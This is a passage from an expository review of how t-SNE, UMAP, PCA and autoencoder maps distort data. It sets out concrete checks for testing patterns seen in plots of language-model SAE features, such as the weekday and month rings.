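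One of their examples shows how this can mislead a biologist. Programs such as MNN and Scanorama merge cells from different experiments, and people often judge them by how well the cells mix on a map. The two programs had mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original space, but on the UMAP maps MNN's cells looked well mixed and Scanorama's looked unmixed.

For their most famous argument, Chari and Pachter built an autoencoder, Picasso, that arranges cells in any outline the user chooses while trying to preserve the distances between them. They used it to make elephant-shaped maps of three datasets, then measured how well the distances between cell types and the spread within each type correlated with those in the original space. The elephant maps did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the distances between types and better on the spread within them. Chari and Pachter concluded that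 the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP maps are also arbitrary.

They consider such maps counterproductive even for exploration, because the user has to explore the method's quirks and the data at the same time. At most, they would show a map as a cartoon after the analysis. Even then, they prefer simpler diagrams that don't try to show every cell, such as a tree of cell types.

### What the elephant gets wrong

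Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected to the choice of measures. Two-dimensional PCA scored highest on both measures, although it drew many cell types on top of one another, as the elephant did. Neither measure penalises this overlap. If every type were five times as wide but its centre stayed in place, the types might overlap completely, yet both correlations would be unchanged.

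Lause and colleagues added four measures, using the same three datasets and the ten nearest neighbours of each cell:

| Measure | What it captures | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour accuracy | How often neighbours on the map belong to the same cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Neighbour recall | Share of the original neighbours that the map keeps | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |
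| Silhouette score | How compact and separate the types are on the map | Higher by more than 0.3 | Lower |
| Adjusted mutual information | How well clusters found on the map match the types | Higher by more than 0.25 | Lower |

Accuracy and recall can differ widely. Suppose a map puts all 500 cells of one type in the right island but shuffles them at random inside it. Its accuracy for those cells is 100%, but it keeps only about 2% of their neighbours. t-SNE and UMAP usually put a cell among others of its type, but much less often beside its true nearest neighbours.

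The silhouette result is weaker evidence. t-SNE and UMAP scored much higher than the original data, which Lause and colleagues take as a sign that the original distances may not be worth preserving. But exaggerated clusters would also raise the score, and Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters almost without limit.

The cell-type labels are another weakness, because the original studies produced them by clustering. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes the same neighbour graph to the clustering and mapping programs, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating a dataset with known classes, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes. The simulation is a good answer to the circularity problem, but it doesn't show how often the methods produce false clusters, since the simulated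 data had real ones.

### Where the two sides differ

The two papers largely agree on how many neighbours the maps preserve. A recall of 15% to 40% corresponds to a Jaccard distance of roughly 0.92 to 0.75, which fits Chari and Pachter's figure of more than 0.7. Chari and Pachter count the missing neighbours as a failure, while Lause and colleagues emphasise that the replacements are usually cells of the same type. Both groups accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using map coordinates for further calculations.

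Two papers appear to conflict on how well a cell's nearest neighbours on a map predict its label. Chari and Pachter found that the 50 nearest neighbours predicted the label less well on a map than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues found that the ten nearest neighbours on a map predicted it at least as well as the ten nearest in the original space. The two tests used different numbers of neighbours and largely different datasets, so both results may be right.

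I think Lause and colleagues are right about the elephant, because a map that keeps cell types apart contains information that the elephant loses. But their reply deals only with the elephant. It doesn't address the MNN and Scanorama example, which is a good reason not to judge from a map how thoroughly two groups mix.

De Bodt and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the reply, give examples from their own work of what exploring data with maps can find. A map of research abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers, and other maps exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels. A researcher could have found all of these by calculation, but only after thinking to look for them. De Bodt and colleagues also observe that clustering programs attract less criticism than maps, although clustering also requires subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more by forcing every point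 into a group.

### Keeping UMAP out of papers

In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) takes a position between the two. He recommends UMAP for exploration but objects to publishing the maps as results.

He first drew 100 points from a single bell curve in three dimensions, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of variables. This distribution is one elongated cloud, but UMAP split the points into separate groups, and repeating the simulation gave a different map. PCA would have given a nearly faithful flat picture, because the first two principal components of this distribution hold about 93% of its variance.

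His second demonstration concerns a UMAP plot published by All of Us, a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The plot showed genetic data coloured by self-reported race, with apparently distinct clusters. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes those clusters as an artefact of UMAP. Irizarry tried the same kind of analysis on a more accessible dataset, with African Americans, Puerto Ricans, Britons, Spaniards and Yoruba people from Nigeria. UMAP separated the two American groups into distinct clusters, with a few members of each in the other's cluster. PCA put the Europeans and the West Africans at opposite ends of its first axis and spread the Americans between them without a clear gap.

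The PCA plot is convincing because it fits what historians and geneticists already know about mixed ancestry in both groups. The plot alone wouldn't be enough, because PCA can hide a real gap. Irizarry also showed only one UMAP map of these people, made with the program's default settings. Other settings might have produced a less dramatic map, but someone who sees only the published figure can't tell.

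Misreadings of published maps can do harm outside research. At the 2024 seminar that led to the review by de Bodt and colleagues, Maximilian Noichl reported that people in racist internet communities had widely shared such maps of human genomes because they seem to show a clear separation between human groups that the data don't support.

De Bodt and colleagues nevertheless see a benefit in publishing maps. Few readers download a dataset, but anyone can look at a map and may notice something its makers missed. That benefit depends on readers knowing which features of the map to ignore, and even specialists often seem not to know.

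### How common misuse is

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers published since 2008. They defined misuse as applying a method to a task that depends on structure the method doesn't aim to preserve. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. They judged PCA and multidimensional scaling more suitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, cluster densities, or the separation of labelled classes.

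t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for the first three tasks, but much less often for the other four. t-SNE accounted for the largest number of misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate. PCA and multidimensional scaling did poorly too, with misuse in around half of the papers that used them. Of all the papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost none reported their settings. The pattern was similar among papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

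These figures are counts of mismatches between methods and tasks, so they don't show how many conclusions were false. The counts also depend on how the tasks were sorted by Jeon and colleagues, who put finding outliers on the list for t-SNE and UMAP, partly because people had done it well in a user study. But Bergam and colleagues' results suggest that both methods show outliers poorly, and moving that task to the other list would change the counts.

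To find out why misuse is so common, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the map was easy to interpret or looked good, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything less familiar. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations, and two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

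Eight specialists in dimensionality reduction gave further explanations. Five said that t-SNE and UMAP have such excellent software that other methods are inconvenient by comparison. Two thought that people might prefer pictures with well-separated clusters. Jeon and colleagues conclude that more papers giving advice won't be enough, and they propose software that warns users about unsuitable choices but leaves the decision to them.

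### Other sciences use PCA more

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers outside computer science use these methods. They counted 21,249 papers that cited a reduction method, and the three most cited were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. They then read 71 papers closely, from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that PCA was by far the most common. The citation count probably understates PCA's use, since many people use it without citing a source.

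The difference from visual analytics is partly due to the data. Among papers that reported the number of original dimensions, the average was 12 in physics, 19 in business, 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. Non-linear methods were more common in chemistry and biology. A language model's vectors have 768 or more dimensions, so they are more like the data in those two fields, and PCA's popularity elsewhere is a weak reason to use it on them.

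Researchers in these fields most often used the plots for confirmation, to check that groups they already knew about were separate. One team measured 41 honey samples with an electronic tongue, a set of chemical sensors. The samples separated on a PCA plot, and the team took this as confirmation that the device could identify the flowers the honey came from. Others first confirmed a known grouping and then explored the same map. In a study of lung disease, researchers checked that t-SNE separated diseased from normal tissue, then coloured the map by two proteins to look for new differences.

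In 65% of the 71 papers, the researchers compared several clusters on the plot, and in 48% they gave meanings to its axes or regions. Cashman and colleagues also found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters on plots made with methods that don't preserve those distances. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and excludes papers with five or fewer citations.

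### Three uses of a plot

Whether a plot is worth using depends on its purpose, which may be to suggest a hypothesis, to display a result established by other means, or to serve as the evidence. For example, a researcher might plot a language model's vectors for true and false statements and find that the two kinds form separate clusters.

There is little objection to using the map only as a hint that the model represents truth. The researcher can try any number of settings, since a false lead wastes only the time needed to check it. The check should use the original vectors and, ideally, new statements, because testing a pattern on the data that suggested it is circular, a mistake known as *double dipping*. For example, if a researcher cuts a single bell curve down the middle and tests whether the two halves have different averages, the test will show that they do. Cashman and colleagues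 found papers in which researchers ran statistical tests on the reduced coordinates themselves, which adds the map's distortions to this problem.

The researcher may instead use the map to illustrate a result established another way, perhaps by training a classifier on the original vectors and testing it on new statements. The caption should then identify that test as the evidence and warn readers not to interpret the gap between the islands. A bar chart of the classifier's accuracy would often be better, because it shows only the result. A map is more useful when readers need to browse many groups at once, such as the topics in a large collection of texts.

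A t-SNE or UMAP map is a poor choice of evidence. When labels chosen in advance match the groups of points on the map, this does show that the vectors contain information about the labels, but a classifier measures that information more directly. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions instead of judging separation by eye.

PCA plots can be better evidence, but only for separation. If a straight line divides two groups on a PCA plot, a flat boundary divides the same points in the original space, because the projection is linear. The honey plot was therefore reasonable evidence about those 41 samples. The absence of a gap proves very little. In another paper that Cashman and colleagues read, PCA failed to distinguish three species of turmeric, but a method that used the species labels separated them. That result needs checking on new plants, because with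 only 42 samples such a method can find a separation by chance.

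## Checking a pattern seen in a plot of language-model features

A t-SNE or UMAP plot can suggest a pattern in a model's vectors but can't establish it, so the pattern needs a separate test. The six checks below go roughly from least to most work. Suppose a UMAP plot of 16,000 SAE features has an island of 40 dots, and most of these features respond to legal language. Each dot stands for a feature's direction, which is the vector the decoder adds to its rebuilt activation vector when the feature is active.

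1. Recompute the neighbours in the original space. For each feature in the island, find the ten features with the highest cosine similarity and count how many of them are also in the island. Chance would give about 0.02 out of ten, so a count of six or seven rules out the possibility that UMAP simply put unrelated features together.
2. Run a clustering program on the original vectors and compare its groups with the islands, for example with the adjusted Rand index. If they agree, the island's border doesn't come from the map alone. There may still be no gap at the border, because many clustering programs will also cut a smooth cloud into pieces.
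3. Repeat the analysis on null data, which resemble the real data but lack the suspected pattern. Shuffling the labels keeps the geometry and tests whether it has anything to do with meaning. Shuffling each coordinate separately keeps its range of values but breaks its connection with the others. Random points from a bell curve with the same covariance keep the overall size and elongation of the cloud but contain no clusters. If the null maps have equally striking islands, chance or the cloud's overall shape can explain the real one. The null runs must include any picking and choosing, such as a search through ten settings for the best map.
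4. Run PCA on the suspected group alone. PCA of all 16,000 features uses its first components for the largest differences in the whole set, which can hide the shape of a small group. If a ring or strand also appears in a PCA plot of the group, the non-linear method didn't create it, although the plot may show only one side of a more complicated shape.
5. Train a *linear probe*, a classifier that separates labels with a flat boundary, on the original vectors and test it on examples it hasn't seen. Success rules out a separation that exists only on the map or only among the plotted points. It means that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.
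6. Change the representation and see whether the model's output changes as the reading predicts. Suppose that moving an activation vector towards the legal features makes the model write more like a lawyer, and that moving it equally far in a random direction doesn't. We can then rule out the possibility that the model ignores the legal direction.

Someone who only wants to know whether related features lie close together can stop after the third check, but a claim about how the model works needs the sixth check.

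### UMAP plots as an argument about superposition

The *superposition hypothesis* is a widely used account of how language models store concepts. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are slightly off perpendicular. In the simplest version, any similarity between two directions comes from crowding and is unrelated to the meaning of the concepts.

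Some interpretability researchers consider this account incomplete, partly because of UMAP plots of SAE features. If it were complete, they argue, a list of the features and what activates each one would cover everything important. The directions would be arranged randomly, and a UMAP plot of them would be a mess. Real plots are full of neighbourhoods of related features, so they conclude that the arrangement must contain something the account leaves out.

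This argument assumes that UMAP turns unstructured data into a mess, but UMAP can also make islands out of a smooth cloud, as in Irizarry's simulation, so islands alone are poor evidence. Related meanings among neighbouring features are better evidence, because UMAP is not given those meanings. But a researcher can check for this without a map, by comparing the cosine similarities of related and unrelated features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found groups of weekday and month features from cosine similarity alone. The conclusion therefore has better support than the argument from UMAP plots provides.

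Other researchers also replied that adding a table of how similar each pair of directions is can't rescue the hypothesis. Such a table fixes the whole arrangement apart from rotations and reflections, so it would contain all the interesting structure. Another reply was that hierarchical clustering, which sorts features into a tree of ever smaller groups, gives more insight into their organisation than UMAP. However, a tree can't easily describe a ring.

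It is also unclear how common such structure is. Engels and colleagues looked through plots of about 500 clusters of features from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Most were not clearly interesting, and in Mistral only the weekday and month clusters were. Some readers suspected a streetlight effect, because a person looking at two-dimensional slices will find only shapes recognisable in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether they missed other structures or whether few exist.

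Similar directions can also come from the way an SAE divides up its input. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. An SAE with ten features spaced them around the circle, so adjacent features pointed in similar directions, and no set of ten was more natural than another. A family of similar features may therefore together cover one continuous region, an arrangement that the SAE's sparsity penalty encourages.

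### Clustering without the map

One team ran the second check on SAE features from GPT-2 Small and from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used HDBSCAN, a clustering program that finds dense regions and labels every point outside them as noise. They ran it on the full-length feature directions, using cosine similarity, so the clusters don't depend on UMAP. They drew UMAP maps afterwards, showing only the features that HDBSCAN had assigned to a cluster.

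HDBSCAN labelled over 90% of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 Small, it assigned about 35% of the features to clusters in one layer and a smaller share in every other layer. The clusters it found were often easy to interpret. One contained 17 features for compass directions, another had five for different uses of the word "side", and a third had seven for days of the week and one for "yesterday". The team worked out what each feature means from the text that activates it, so these interpretations don't depend on the map either.

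The maps are much weaker evidence. The team left out the noise, which removed most of the features that could have filled the gaps. A map of the densest tenth of the features will tend to have islands even if the full set is mostly continuous. The team also noticed that the maps of nearby layers looked alike, for example in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, but this observation is based only on the maps. They could test it by comparing matching features' neighbours in the original space from layer to layer.

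"Noise" here means only that a feature isn't in a dense region. Distances between points become more alike in high dimensions, so a meaningful feature can easily lack close neighbours. Small clusters can also arise by chance, since the team allowed clusters of three in at least some runs, and a few sets of three among 16,000 random directions will be unusually close. Running HDBSCAN on random directions with the same covariance would show how many such clusters to expect, but the team didn't report this comparison. They also tried two other clustering programs, with mixed results.

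Another option is to replace the map with a display based on the original distances. Yan, Liu and colleagues do this in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, using a method called *ball mapper*. It picks some features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, until every feature is inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node in a graph, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. Because the method measures the radius in the original space, features in the same node are close to one another in that space.

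Yan and colleagues tried this on features from Gemma-2-2B. One node contained three features related to music albums. Two of them were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP had distorted the distance between them. Another node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which connected the food features to the animal features. A flat map easily hides such a connection because it gives each feature a single place.

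Ball mapper can also mislead. A chain of overlapping balls led from mathematics to computer science, but the features at the two ends of such a chain may have little in common, because small differences add up along it. The graph also depends on the radius of the balls, which the program shrinks by default until no node has more than five features. One of the two layouts places each node at the average UMAP position of its features, which reintroduces UMAP's distortion, so only the links and the contents of the nodes are reliable in that layout. The choice of features to display depends on automatically written descriptions, whose quality Yan and colleagues name as a key limitation.

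### Comparing SAE features with chance

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used null data to test whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. They took about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. For each pair of features, they counted how often both were active within the same 256 tokens, then grouped the features by these counts without using their directions. When they made two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Each group occupied its own region of a t-SNE map, which Li and colleagues used only for display.

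They measured the relationship in the original space in two ways. First, they grouped the features again, by cosine similarity, and calculated how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. Second, they trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction and tested it on a fifth of the features. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above what it achieved with random directions.

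Chance can't explain these results, but the number of standard deviations doesn't measure how strong the relationship is, because it rises with the number of features even if the relationship stays the same. The null data also contain no relationship at all, so even a simple one can score well above them. If activation vectors for code all differ from those for prose in one shared direction, that difference alone might produce much of the effect. To find out whether there is finer structure, a researcher could remove this direction and repeat the test.

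Li and colleagues also asked whether the features form clusters or one elongated cloud. They reduced the directions to their 100 largest principal components and estimated the *entropy* of the points, a measure of how spread out they are. A bell curve has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so they used the shortfall from that maximum to measure clustering. The bell curve is the right null for the question, but the result is hard to interpret. They conclude that the features cluster most strongly in the middle layers, yet they also report that the shortfall is smaller there, which by their definition would mean less clustering. Estimates of entropy from nearest neighbours are also biased in 100 dimensions, so applying the same estimator to random points from the bell curve would be safer than comparing its result with a formula.

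Li and colleagues had less success at first when they searched for analogies. If "man" is to "woman" as "king" is to "queen", the four vectors should form a parallelogram. They looked for such shapes by clustering the differences between pairs of SAE features and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own vectors for known word pairs, where differences in word length had obscured the pattern. Projecting the vectors onto directions that separate the known types of relation made the parallelograms much clearer. But a method that uses the relation labels can also make random data look tidier, so the improvement needs checking on new word pairs.

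### Maps and probes of a text detector

In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) used linear probes to check maps of Pangram 3.3.2, their company's detector of AI-written text, which is a fine-tuned language model. They recorded its 5,120-number activation vectors at every second layer and plotted them with PCA, UMAP and t-SNE. In all three kinds of plot, human and AI documents are farther apart in later layers.

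For each layer, they trained a probe on 400 documents and tested it on another 100. Test accuracy was 83% after layer 2 and 100% at layer 24. Separate test documents are essential because a flat boundary can split 400 points in 5,120 dimensions with almost any labeling. But with only 100 test documents, a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

In the t-SNE and UMAP maps, the AI documents also grouped by the family of models that had written them, such as OpenAI's or Google's, although the detector was trained without these labels. A probe of the vectors identified which of six families had written a held-out document with up to 91% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The vectors therefore contain this information, and the grouping is not an artifact of the maps.

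The detector may not need this information, however. In version 3.2, the family clusters were weaker and the probe's accuracy fell after layer 12, but this version was better than 3.1 at telling human from AI text. Perhaps the other versions retain the information only because different models write differently.

### The days of the week, from a cluster to an intervention

The ring of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found has passed more of these checks than most patterns. They clustered SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Mistral without using a flat map. For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. Mistral's SAEs had 65,536 features each, too many for the same program, so they linked each feature to the two most similar ones, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set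 of features as a cluster.

A cluster of directions alone doesn't show how the model arranges the days, so Engels and colleagues rebuilt the model's activation vectors using only the features in one cluster. This removes most of what else the model represents at each token. They left out tokens where none of the cluster's features was active, then applied PCA to the rebuilt vectors. For the weekdays, the first component mostly reflected how strongly the features were active. Plotting the second and third components showed the seven days in calendar order around a ring.

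The ring shape alone is weak evidence, because seven equidistant points can also project to a perfect heptagon. The order of the days is much better evidence. Seven points can go around a ring in 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. Checking four pairs of components raises that chance to only about 1 in 90. The months also formed a ring in the right order, and twelve points have nearly 20 million possible orders, so even thousands of plots would be unlikely to produce that match by accident. In Mistral, "weekend" also appeared between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

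Engels and colleagues also wanted to know whether each ring was one two-dimensional feature or two simpler ones. They tested whether any rotation of the axes would make the two coordinates statistically independent, and measured how many points lay in a narrow band, where many would fall if the feature were mostly one-dimensional. They combined the two results into a score for each of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters. The weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The score helps narrow a search, but eight clusters ranked above the weekdays, so a high score doesn't guarantee a shape that anyone can interpret.

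To find out whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday:

| Model | Weekday questions correct, of 49 | Month questions correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has both rings. A clear ring therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

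Engels and colleagues ran the interventions on the two larger models. They fitted a probe that maps the activation vector at the day's token to the day's position on a circle. They then moved the vector to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the questions. If the model uses this plane, moving the vector from Monday's position to Thursday's should make it answer "two days from Monday" with Saturday instead of Wednesday.

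They made 294 such changes for the weekdays and compared the old and new answers' *logits*, the scores a model turns into probabilities. With a circle fitted directly to the activation vectors at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit ended up 2.58 higher on average, which corresponds to the new answer being about 13 times as likely as the old one. With the plane from the SAE cluster, the difference was 2.01, or about 7.5 times as likely. The SAE plane worked better when they reused it at layer 6, with a difference of 2.32, but the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

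In early layers, changing only the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector. Engels and colleagues also moved vectors to points inside and outside the circle, and in layer 5 of Mistral the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the model reads the day from this plane.

### Structure in the data or in the model

Researchers often object that structure in activation vectors may come from the dataset and play no part in the model's computation. Suppose a small model receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treats them as unrelated. If every pair in the dataset lies on a spiral, a plot of the model's activation vectors will also show a spiral, perhaps a stretched one. The first five checks will all confirm the spiral, since it is in the vectors. But the model doesn't use it, so studying it won't help explain how the model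 works.

Text could produce the calendar rings in a similar way. Suppose each season appears *a* times near itself, *b* times near each neighbouring season and *c* times near the opposite one. A simple way to make word vectors is to use the leading eigenvectors of this table of counts as coordinates. (Multiplying an eigenvector by the table only rescales it.) Two of the eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both scaled by *a* − *c*. They put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which is a ring in calendar order. These two rank above the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) whenever neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones.

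In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues proved that this kind of symmetry determines the geometry in word-vector models, including a circle for the months. Their predictions also matched large language models. The geometry persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months appear. They attribute this to an underlying variable that controls the statistics, and for months the natural candidate is the time of year. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

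However, a model can learn a ring from word statistics and then rely on it. The interventions by Engels and colleagues partly answer the objection, because changing the position on the ring changed the model's answers. If the ring had been unused, like the spiral, moving along it would have had no effect.

### How far interventions answer the objection

An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. A direction similar to the one the model uses will also change the output, and a large change can push a vector so far outside its usual range that the model behaves oddly. An intervention can also fail because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size helps identify effects caused by the size of the change, but doesn't help with the other two problems.

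Interventions don't always reveal which features the model uses. Suppose a model keeps track of colour and shape separately, and the data contain blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. A sparse autoencoder may learn four features, one for each combination, because then only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two. Changing the "blue square" feature will change the output, even though the model has no single variable for blue squares.

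In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied in more detail how a model does calendar arithmetic. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models that Engels and colleagues used, and found the ring of months at the token for the month in the question. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the ring.

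The evidence comes from copying part of an activation vector from one question to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests it gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers when copied into an addition problem, so the copied part couldn't have held just a position on a ring of twelve months.

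The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, at the last token of the question. At that token, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model adds using other rings, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The position on the ring with period 10 gives the last digit of the sum. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the addition. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

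This is compatible with the interventions on the weekday ring. Changing the day on the ring changes which number the model adds, so the answer changes as predicted even if the model never rotates anything. Engels and colleagues showed that the plane encodes the day of the week, but their further claim that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks seems wrong, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

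It is also unclear whether the points between the days on the ring mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's vector slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous ring of time. The interpretability company Goodfire found a rough circle of weekdays in Llama's internal vectors and output probabilities, and modelled the outputs as a continuous path along which probability shifts from one day to the next.

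Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this reading in Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 28, near the end of the network, moving a vector around the ring changed the output fairly smoothly. In layer 2, the output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them.

Gupta and colleagues also used phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", as a control for the small shifts caused by time of day. These phrases moved the vector about as far around the ring as adding a clock time did, which was at most 6.3 degrees. Adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the ring moved the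 prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The vector therefore contains information about time of day that affects the output, but not through its position on the ring.

Ordinary text can make the ring look more continuous than it is. In 32,799 web excerpts that ended with a weekday, the vectors for each day were scattered by about 0.65 times the ring's radius, so many dots fell between the days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the vectors for all seven days in the same way. Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, and the dots formed seven separate clusters.

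Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the switch-like response comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, although some of it remained after they removed these scores. Weekdays are also discrete. A continuous concept, such as colour, might fill the space between its examples, but the researchers leave testing this to future work.

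## Reading the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder

The checks in the last section used the original vectors because t-SNE and UMAP normally produce only a set of positions. An autoencoder also produces a decoder, which turns any position on the map back into a full-length vector. A low reconstruction loss means the latent vectors hold nearly everything needed to rebuild the inputs, but it isn't enough reason to trust a plot of them, because the loss depends only on the decoder's output and not on where the encoder puts the points.

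### Two perfect autoencoders with different maps

Suppose the data lie on a line from 0 to 10, and the latent space is also a line. One encoder copies *x*. Another copies *x* up to 5 and stretches the rest ninefold, mapping each *x* above 5 to 5 + 9(*x* − 5). Its decoder undoes the stretch, and both autoencoders rebuild every input perfectly.

| Input | Position with the copying encoder | Position with the stretching encoder |
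|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 7 | 7 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |

The stretching encoder makes the gap from 6 to 7 look nine times as wide as the gap from 4 to 5, and the upper half of the data fills 90% of the plot. Even nearest neighbours can change. The input 5.2 is closer to 5 than 4.5 is, but the encoder moves 5.2 to 6.8, so 4.5 ends up closer.

The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Take an encoder *E*, a decoder *D* and any invertible function *h*. If we apply *h* after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder, the two cancel:

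(*D* ∘ *h*⁻¹) ∘ (*h* ∘ *E*) = *D* ∘ *E*

An autoencoder's latent space can be stretched or bent without changing the outputs or the reconstruction loss, as long as the decoder undoes the change. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (Lee, 2023) compares this freedom to the choice of a projection for a world map. Mercator's projection preserves angles and the Gall-Peters projection preserves areas, but reconstruction loss gives no reason to prefer one property over the other.

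A real network can't represent every possible *h*, and training may favour some over others. This is easiest to see when the encoder and decoder are both linear. Many training programs add *weight decay*, a small penalty on the squares of the network's weights. Stretching one latent direction by a factor *s* multiplies the encoder's share of the penalty for that direction by *s*² and the decoder's by 1/*s*². If each share starts at 1, a ninefold stretch raises the total from 2 to about 81. Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) proved in *Geometric Autoencoders* that if a linear autoencoder has the smallest weights that give the best possible reconstruction, it draws the same map as PCA, apart from a rotation or reflection. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the ordinary deep autoencoders tested in the paper drew badly distorted maps even with weight decay.

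Retraining a model shows how much of its latent space is arbitrary. Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma (2022), in *Learning meaningful representations of protein sequences*, trained the same model five times on one family of proteins, changing only the random seed. The model was a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which adds random noise to the latent vectors during training and penalises departures from a bell-curve distribution. They divided each run's distances by that run's average. The distance between the same two proteins then had a typical standard deviation of 0.23 across the runs, nearly a quarter of the average distance.

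### Measuring lengths through the decoder

We can correct the stretched line using the decoder, whose slope is 1 below position 5 and 1/9 above it. The gap from 6 to 7 is 9 units long in latent space, but its decoded length is 9 × 1/9 = 1, the same as the gap from 4 to 5. From 4 to 7, the latent distance is 19, but the decoded length is 1 + 18 × 1/9 = 3, which is correct. Measuring latent lengths by their decoded lengths defines the *pullback metric*.

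With more dimensions, a table of slopes called the *Jacobian*, *J*, replaces the single slope. It has one row for each number in the decoder's output and one column for each latent coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that coordinate. A small latent step *v* becomes the step *Jv* after decoding, and the squared length of *Jv* is

*v*ᵀ(*J*ᵀ*J*)*v*

so the matrix *J*ᵀ*J* is all we need to measure small steps. For a two-dimensional map it has only four entries, however long the original vectors are. Suppose the decoder turns the position (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *b*/9, 0). Then *J*ᵀ*J* has 1 and 1/81 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of length 1 along *a* keeps its length, while one along *b* shrinks to √(1/81), or 1/9.

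*J* usually varies from place to place, so the length of a longer path is the sum of many small steps. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, called a *geodesic*. This path stays on the surface formed by the decoder's outputs in the original space, so points on neighboring layers of a rolled-up sheet can be far apart by this measure even if the layers nearly touch. Someone who wants the straight-line distance between two inputs can compute it from the original vectors.

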